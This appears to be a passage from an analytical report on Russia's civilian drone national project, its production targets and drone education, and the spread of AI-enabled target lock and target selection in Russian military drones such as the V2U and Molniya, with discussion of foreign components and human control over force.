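These figures are all plans, and actual government spending on the project in 2024 and 2025 remains unclear. Tatarstan had directed 2 billion rubles to the project by 1 July 2026, according to Татар-информ's *В Татарстане на развитие беспилотных авиационных систем направили 2 млрд рублей* (2026). If that covers only the first half of the year, Tatarstan had received almost 8 percent of the national plan for 2026.

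### How many civilian drones Russia makes

Belousov's target of 32,500 drones a year excludes those for education. He called it almost three times current production, which implies that Russia was then making 11,000 or 12,000 a year. The same Kyiv Independent report cites a ministry count of about 6,000 for 2023, but the ministry's data were incomplete, which may explain the difference.

Putin said in Togliatti that civilian drone production had grown more than 2.5 times in 2024, according to TASS's *Civilian drones production surge by 2.5 times in 2024*. That gives about 15,000 drones if the base was 6,000, or 27,500 if it was 11,000. The lower figure is more likely, because the higher one would have nearly met Russia's 2030 target in the project's first year, and officials would very likely have publicized that.

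In July 2025, Mishustin said that state support had raised drone production to three times the planned volume, according to *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update July 25, 2025* (Stepanenko, Mappes and colleagues, 2025). He did not say what the planned volume was. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his government's subsequent proposal to lower production targets.

### The proposed new strategy

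On 28 October 2025 the Industry and Trade Ministry published a draft strategy to replace the one from 2023. The table compares the baseline targets for Russian-made systems in the two documents, as given in Interfax's *Industry and Trade Ministry proposes updated strategy for developing Russia's unmanned aviation* (2025). Each figure is a total for several years.

| Period | 2023 strategy | 2025 draft | Yearly average in the draft |
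|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2026 | 52,100 | 45,410 | about 11,400 |
| 2027–2030 | 105,500 | 93,371 | about 23,300 |
| 2031–2035 | 177,700 | 228,564 | about 45,700 |

The ministry thus cut its targets up to 2030 by more than a tenth and raised the later target by more than a quarter. Production could still average 23,300 a year in 2027–2030 and reach 32,500 in the final year if it rises steeply.

CSIS gives much larger numbers for the same draft, around 130,000 systems by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. These are probably running totals, since Interfax's figures for each period add up to about 139,000 systems by the end of 2030 and 367,000 by the end of 2035. The CSIS summary presents the 130,000 as annual production, which cannot be right if Interfax's targets are correct, because one year's output would exceed the total for the four years from 2027 to 2030.

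Reports on the 2023 strategy contain a similar mistake. Interfax wrote in its opening paragraph that the market would reach around one million drones a year by 2035. Strategy Partners, a Russian consultancy, lists 989,500 as the total for 2031–2035, or just under 200,000 a year. That total also covers the whole market, including foreign drones and those that service companies need.

The draft targets are also hard to reconcile with Putin's growth figure. If Russia made 6,000 civilian drones in 2023 and 15,000 in 2024, the draft leaves about 24,400 for 2025 and 2026 together, fewer per year than in 2024. Either Putin counted drones that the ministry excludes, or the ministry expected production to fall.

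The 2023 strategy set a target of 52 percent for the Russian share of the market in 2023–2026, but a government plan from January 2026 expects 45.9 percent in 2026, according to TASS. The share is then to reach 70.3 percent in 2030, with the biggest gains in the last two years. However, the 93,371 Russian systems that the draft plans for 2027–2030 are only 15 percent of the 631,323 in its market forecast. The ministry may be measuring the share by value or leaving out some types of drone, and outsiders cannot check whether it meets the target without knowing its method.

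Public discussion of the draft closed on 11 November 2025. The government does not appear to have adopted it, and CSIS still called it a draft in 2026. In July 2026 Putin ordered a broader national strategy for autonomous systems to 2036. An association of manufacturers and operators drafted it and sent the draft to the Economy Ministry in mid-November, according to CNews's *В России создадут общую инфраструктуру зарядки и обслуживания БПЛА* (2026). The draft proposes shared sites for charging, servicing and parking unmanned vehicles, paid for with public and private money. Коммерсантъ reported that other ministries still had to agree to it. It is unclear how the broader strategy would fit with the aviation strategy.

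### Is the project civilian?

Officially, the drones are for farming, supervising construction, mapping and delivering goods to hard-to-reach places. Putin still described the programme this way on 5 December 2026. He called permission to fly one of the most important issues for drone development, mentioned deliveries of humanitarian cargo and said that civilian drones must not fall on people's heads, according to RT's *Путин назвал тему разрешения полётов ключевой для развития сферы беспилотников* (2026).

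These are real civilian problems, and the project has funding for them. An army does not need civil certification to use FPV drones in combat. CSIS nevertheless argues that the new test ranges, factories and traffic systems will also speed up military drone development. It considers it "highly likely" that civilian investment will add to military capability, though it acknowledges that it has little information about Russia's classified programmes.

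Military Times more bluntly calls the civilian guise "little more than a thin veil of plausible deniability". Its best evidence comes from Tatarstan, where one of the project's specialised centres has become the site of the Yelabuga factory that assembles the Geran-2. The company running production there, Albatross, used to specialise in farming technology, and its agricultural drone now flies surveillance missions against Ukraine. Another company, Integrated Robotics Technologies, presented itself as a maker of agricultural and industrial drones while secretly marketing ones that explode on impact. These cases show that civilian drone makers can easily become arms suppliers and that the state has located the two together, but they don't prove that money from the national project paid for a Geran.

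The strategy's list of customers also includes a non-civilian body, the National Guard. Interfax names it among the main state buyers of drones from 2018 to 2022, along with the emergencies, agriculture and education ministries.

### Drones in schools

The government wants 75 percent of schools to offer drone courses by 2030, according to the Estonian service. Learning to build and fly drones could lead to a job in surveying as easily as in the army. The argument that the courses serve the army depends on what some of the programmes teach and who backs them.

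Stepanenko and colleagues, drawing largely on the Russian opposition outlet The Insider, describe several programmes that introduce children to drones. In Berloga, a video game that Putin approved in July 2022, children fly virtual drones to deliver supplies and defend against aerial targets. The developers claim more than 600,000 participants and hope these children will go on to program and build real drones. Some move on to the Sirius educational centre, where more than 80 percent of the partner organisations have direct links to the defence industry. Since 2023, the Archipelago programme has taught participants, including students over 14, to carry out reconnaissance and strike enemy targets. Organisers of the military-patriotic game Zarnitsa 2.0 said in April 2025 that over 240,000 students had completed its drone course, which is open to children as young as seven.

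The Insider also interviewed a 17-year-old drone instructor, who said, "We were forbidden to say that it was necessary in war", according to Military Times. He said the students came up with civilian applications for their work instead.

One teenager's account and an opposition outlet's investigation are not conclusive, and Berloga began before the national project existed. The evidence from Yelabuga is stronger because part of it comes from Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's television channel. In a 2025 documentary about the Geran factory, the channel said that ninth graders and students from the local Alabuga Polytech college were helping to build the drones. Independent Russian-language outlets had reported in 2023 that the college was recruiting students aged 15 to 17 for this work. In Yelabuga, technical education directly supplies workers for arms production, whether or not the national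 project pays for it.

### Why both official figures can be true

The target of 32,500 civilian drones a year looks small compared with the more than 1.5 million drones that Putin said the armed forces received in 2024. At the rate he cited of 4,000 FPV drones a day, industry would supply 32,500 in about eight days.

The two figures cover different products for different customers. The FPV drones that make up most of the military total usually fly only once, so the army needs a constant supply, while a farm or mapping company can use one drone for years. Civilian planners also use the unmanned aviation system as their unit of count, and one system can include several drones and their control station.

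Military drones also fall outside the strategy's categories. The National Technology Initiative (НТИ), a state-backed technology programme, bases its breakdown of the market on the strategy's eight current civilian uses and one future use. It adds a separate segment called "special purpose", a common Russian term for military and security equipment.

The boundary is less clear when a civilian drone is later sent to the front. Suppose a company makes 100 survey drones and sells 80 to the land registry and 20 to a charity, which sends them to the front. The Industry and Trade Ministry could reasonably count all 100 as civilian production. The Defence Ministry might also count the 20 among the drones the forces received, or leave them out because it never bought them. Neither ministry has explained how it treats such cases.

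## How AI and autonomy entered the production priorities

Russian officials often speak of artificial intelligence in drones without explaining what the drone would do by itself. A drone can perform one function without an operator's input and still need a person for everything else. Four functions matter in this war:

- Navigation without satellite signals: the drone holds its course, for example by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain.
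- Target lock: an operator picks the target, and the drone keeps to it for the last part of the flight.
- Target selection: the drone searches for the kinds of object its developers trained it to recognise and picks one to attack.
- Coordination: several drones adjust to one another's movements or divide up a task.

Some autonomous navigation technology is old. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by matching terrain images in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons.

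AI in command systems processes information and helps officers make decisions. An army could use it without having any autonomous drones.

### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

The operator of an ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to see through its camera and steer it. Jamming can cut that link, and so can hills or buildings as the drone descends. A drone with target lock can finish the attack without the link. A fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, but it adds weight and shortens the drone's range.

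Jamming of satellite signals also creates demand for other ways to navigate. Ukrainian military intelligence found only one satellite navigation module in the V2U, a Russian attack drone, and thought this was probably because of Ukrainian jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*.

Removing the radio altogether also leaves Ukrainian detectors with no signal to pick up. Molfar argues that at long range, an operator without satellite communications or a chain of relays can attack only places with known coordinates. A drone that finds its own targets could attack moving ones.

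### What officials asked for

On 2 November 2021, almost four months before the invasion, Putin told his defence chiefs to develop Russia's drones further, "in particular through the use of artificial intelligence", according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. He did not specify what the AI should do. AI in drones was therefore a presidential aim before the full-scale war made jamming an urgent problem.

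He again spoke in general terms at the Commission's St Petersburg meeting in September 2024, where he called for AI as one of several ways to improve drones. TASS reported that he had seen drones with AI software at the Special Technology Center that day, but he did not explain what the software did.

In April 2025 the emphasis moved to command systems. Putin asked the Commission for more "protected domestic software and AI products" in automated battle command, according to the Kremlin transcript. His remarks on drones that day covered supply and improvement, but not AI. He said that the first to use AI would have huge advantages, but he raised it near the end, after lasers and satellites, and called it "the latest trend discussed at all meetings". CSIS overstates his position when it describes him as framing AI as the defining factor in the future of Russian defence.

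Belousov was much more specific on 17 December 2025. TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025) reports that he told the Defence Ministry's board AI would help commanders make decisions. He also said that deliveries of unmanned systems with autonomous navigation and automatic target acquisition had begun that year and would grow exponentially in 2026. "Automatic target acquisition" could mean target lock or target selection. Target lock is more likely because Russia was already using it on large numbers of cheap drones.

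On 26 December Putin discussed AI with the permanent members of the Security Council, according to OECD's *Russia Discusses AI Development for National Defense* (2025). Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025) reports that, addressing Belousov, he introduced the item as "additional measures" for developing AI for national security and defence. The published remarks do not describe the measures. The same article says he named AI as a main area of development at a separate meeting on the armament programme. TASS's *Putin holds meeting on state armament programs, defense industry development* (2025) dates that meeting to the same day.

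In January 2026 Putin called for far more autonomous systems "in all spheres of life" and objected to barriers in their way, according to Interfax's *Russia should dramatically increase use of autonomous systems* (2026). In February he created a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of technology companies.

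The Kremlin's AI meeting in April mainly concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* reports that Putin wanted these models to be as Russian as possible and ordered a plan for introducing AI across the economy and government by 2030. The article links this to defence, but its description of foreign neural networks as a "digital time bomb" appears to be the outlet's own. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) describes a meeting about the economy, social services and public administration. Neither article mentions any function of a military drone.

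When the Commission reviewed the new arms programmes on 18 September 2026, Putin said only that work on "advanced digital technologies and artificial intelligence" would continue under them, RIA Novosti reported. That could cover drones, command systems or both. Of these statements, only Belousov's mentions anything a drone would do by itself.

### What the strategies add

The Russian government updated its 2019 national AI strategy in February 2024. According to CSIS, the strategy describes AI as important for growth, quality of life and national security. It also notes Russia's limited access to advanced computing, so it focuses on applying methods developed elsewhere. Its targets for 2030 include 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from 3,048 in 2022, and nearly fourteen times the computing capacity. Neither target is specific to drones.

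The draft drone strategy's research priorities include autonomous navigation, swarm control, computer vision and communications that withstand interference. Computer vision could help a drone recognise a tank or find a forest fire. CSIS lists no priority for selecting targets, as one would expect in an officially civilian document.

### The evidence on the V2U

Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study compares these aims with the drones Russia actually uses. Bondar used only open sources: official documents, media reports, leaders' statements, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel. Foreign specialists on the Russian military helped check the interpretations. In the Telegram channels, some of them closed, engineers and volunteers discuss failures that a ministry would not publicise. The evidence from wreckage comes from Ukraine, which has an interest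 in drawing attention to the threat.

Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian intelligence traced the drone to a display in Kazan in September 2024 and that its first known attack came in February 2025.

The best evidence of the V2U's autonomy comes from drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025. They had no modem or other external communication system, but had enough computing power for image recognition. V2Us recovered in June and July had modems, which could connect them to an operator. Without a link, an operator could not have chosen the later drones' targets after launch. However, someone could have set their destinations beforehand, so the missing modem does not prove that the drones selected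 their own targets. For evidence of that, CSIS relies on Ukrainian reports about the software and on the drones' behaviour in flight.

The V2U drone's behaviour is weaker evidence of autonomy. CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and attacked. Long War Journal attributes an account of such an attack in the village of Velykyi Burluk to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects recovered drones. The attack happened before V2Us without modems appeared. An operator could fly the earlier ones manually, so a person may have spotted the vehicles and directed the attack. CSIS also thinks the drones may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

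Other analysts were cautious about what the V2U could recognise. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, it could easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, but not the civilian vehicles that both armies use near the front. John Hardie, who wrote the Long War Journal analysis, suggested that either the drones at Velykyi Burluk could not tell civilian targets from military ones or their developers treated civilian vehicles as legitimate targets.

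The main sceptical assessment, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), argued that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with that operator. This fits the V2Us with modems well enough, but not the later ones, which had no way to communicate.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

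The most detailed evidence since then concerns the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. On 6 July 2026 one killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian officials and drone experts think people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there, probably propane tanks. They think it crashed into a wall on the way.

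Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas, on Molniyas that struck the city. Ukrainian officials said the computers were unencrypted and contained terrain images and code that revealed which objects the drones could recognise. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the computers were its products.

This is better evidence of target selection than anything public about the V2U, though it has gaps. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The drone's choice was also narrow, because people had chosen the petrol station. Dubow (2026) omits this in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writing that the drone "determined targets on its own".

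Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. So either nobody died at Velykyi Burluk, or the evidence of autonomy there is too weak for it to count as a documented case.

It is unclear how many of these drones Russia uses. On 3 July Beskrestnov, now an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia was deploying them "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Meduza describes tests that began in May and reports that until then both armies had used machine vision at scale only for target lock.

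In September, experts consulted by the Russian state outlet RT praised Russia's results in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026). The article starts from Beskrestnov's statement that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI drones, so it does not independently confirm that claim. That month, McAuliffe (2026) judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly operate within a few years.

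Russia clearly uses target lock routinely and has very probably tested target selection in combat. Coordination without an operator is the least certain of the four functions.

### Foreign components and self-sufficiency

Nvidia computers have turned up in both the V2U and the Molniya, although the company does not sell them in Russia. To see how common such dependence on foreign parts is, CSIS took a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 foreign components from Russian weapons and kept the 705 from drones that could support AI functions.

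| Component | Number identified | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | about 57 percent |
| Memory | 122 | about 69 percent |
| Sensors | 118 | about 38 percent |

Together these shares come to about 56 percent. Chinese companies account for less than 9 percent, but that understates Russia's dependence on China. CSIS assigns each component to the country where its manufacturer is headquartered, and it calls China the main channel through which restricted electronics still reach Russia. Ten of the 55 companies in one Ukrainian sanctions package aimed at AI drones are Chinese, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *President enacts NSDC decision on sanctions against companies*.

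The count of 465 includes every processor that could in theory run AI, and many may not actually run it. The count also covers only what Ukraine recovered and catalogued, which is not a representative sample of Russian production.

The figures are hard to reconcile with Putin's insistence in November 2025 that defence rely exclusively on domestically developed AI. Developers can write software in Russia and still run it on American computers, and CSIS found that much of the software also originates abroad. Russian developers adapt freely downloadable models from American, French and Chinese companies. So far, Russia has learned to adapt and assemble foreign technology under sanctions. That may be enough for mass production as long as suitable computers cost a few hundred dollars and are widely available from resellers.

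### State priority or garage project?

Russian drones may have gained autonomy because the state made it a priority and paid for it. Dubow takes roughly this view, crediting Russia's heavy investment in narrow uses of AI, though the country lags in the most advanced models. Alternatively, engineers and volunteers may have developed what worked before the state paid to scale it up.

The Molniya supports the second explanation. Volunteers designed it in informal workshops, and the first reports of its use came in May 2024. The government then financed larger production, and a company called Sudoplatov took charge of it. All the mass-produced versions have a basic target lock, which follows an object without recognising it. A Molniya cost about $300 at first, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. CSIS reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025.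 Belousov has said he is fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly".

Kronshtadt, the maker of the Orion drone, relied heavily on state contracts. It had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used them in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Zala Aero, which makes the Lancet, also sells drones to civilian customers. The Lancet has an AI feature that refines its final approach, though people on the ground still choose the target. CSIS thinks this feature comes from software the company uses to monitor energy sites and fires.

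The Molniya's origins explain its ability to lock onto a target better than its ability to select one. Long War Journal could not establish who developed the V2U, and it is unclear who gave the Zaporizhzhia Molniyas their targeting system. According to Molfar, the Defence Ministry knew of work on drone guidance by 2023, when a co-founder of the drone maker Albatross told it about talks with a software team on guidance for FPV drones.

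Jamming probably explains more of the shift toward autonomy than either account does. Ukraine, which has a different procurement system, has also adopted target lock and begun testing target selection. The Russian state's clearest contribution was the money to mass-produce a successful design.

### Human control over the use of force

Human control is usually divided into three types. With a human in the loop, an operator makes the final decision to attack. With a human on the loop, the system can select and attack targets while an operator supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system does this without human intervention. Target lock keeps a human in the loop. A V2U that had no means of communication and selected its own target would operate with the human out of the loop.

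The Russian documents that CSIS describes contain little on limits for military AI. A draft concept for AI regulation from August 2025 calls for a "human-centered approach" and a ban on harming people, which would be hard to apply to weapons. The draft AI law published for discussion in March 2026 would regulate civilian developers and users from September 2027, but it exempts defence and security. CSIS also reports that Russian officials favour minimal restrictions on fully autonomous weapons, while China has repeatedly stressed international limits.

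CSIS mentions no Russian rule that requires a person to approve a strike. Such a rule may exist in classified military orders, or Russia may have addressed the question in its papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons.

Such a rule would not guarantee much by itself. Molfar cites Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, who studied AI that helps officers choose targets. The officer formally decides, but the system selects the possible targets, and people tend to trust its suggestions over their own judgement. The faster the suggestions arrive, the less time there is to check each one. The AI in command systems that Putin asked for in April 2025 could therefore also weaken human control if officers use it to choose targets.

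McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will displace human judgement about proportionate force and civilian safety. Rights groups and the Red Cross oppose AI weapons that operate without human control. Some experts reply that a weapon able to recognise its target is safer than a shell or an unguided bomb. Whether it is safer depends on what its developers trained it to attack, and local air defence officials say the targets in Zaporizhzhia included petrol pumps and propane tanks.
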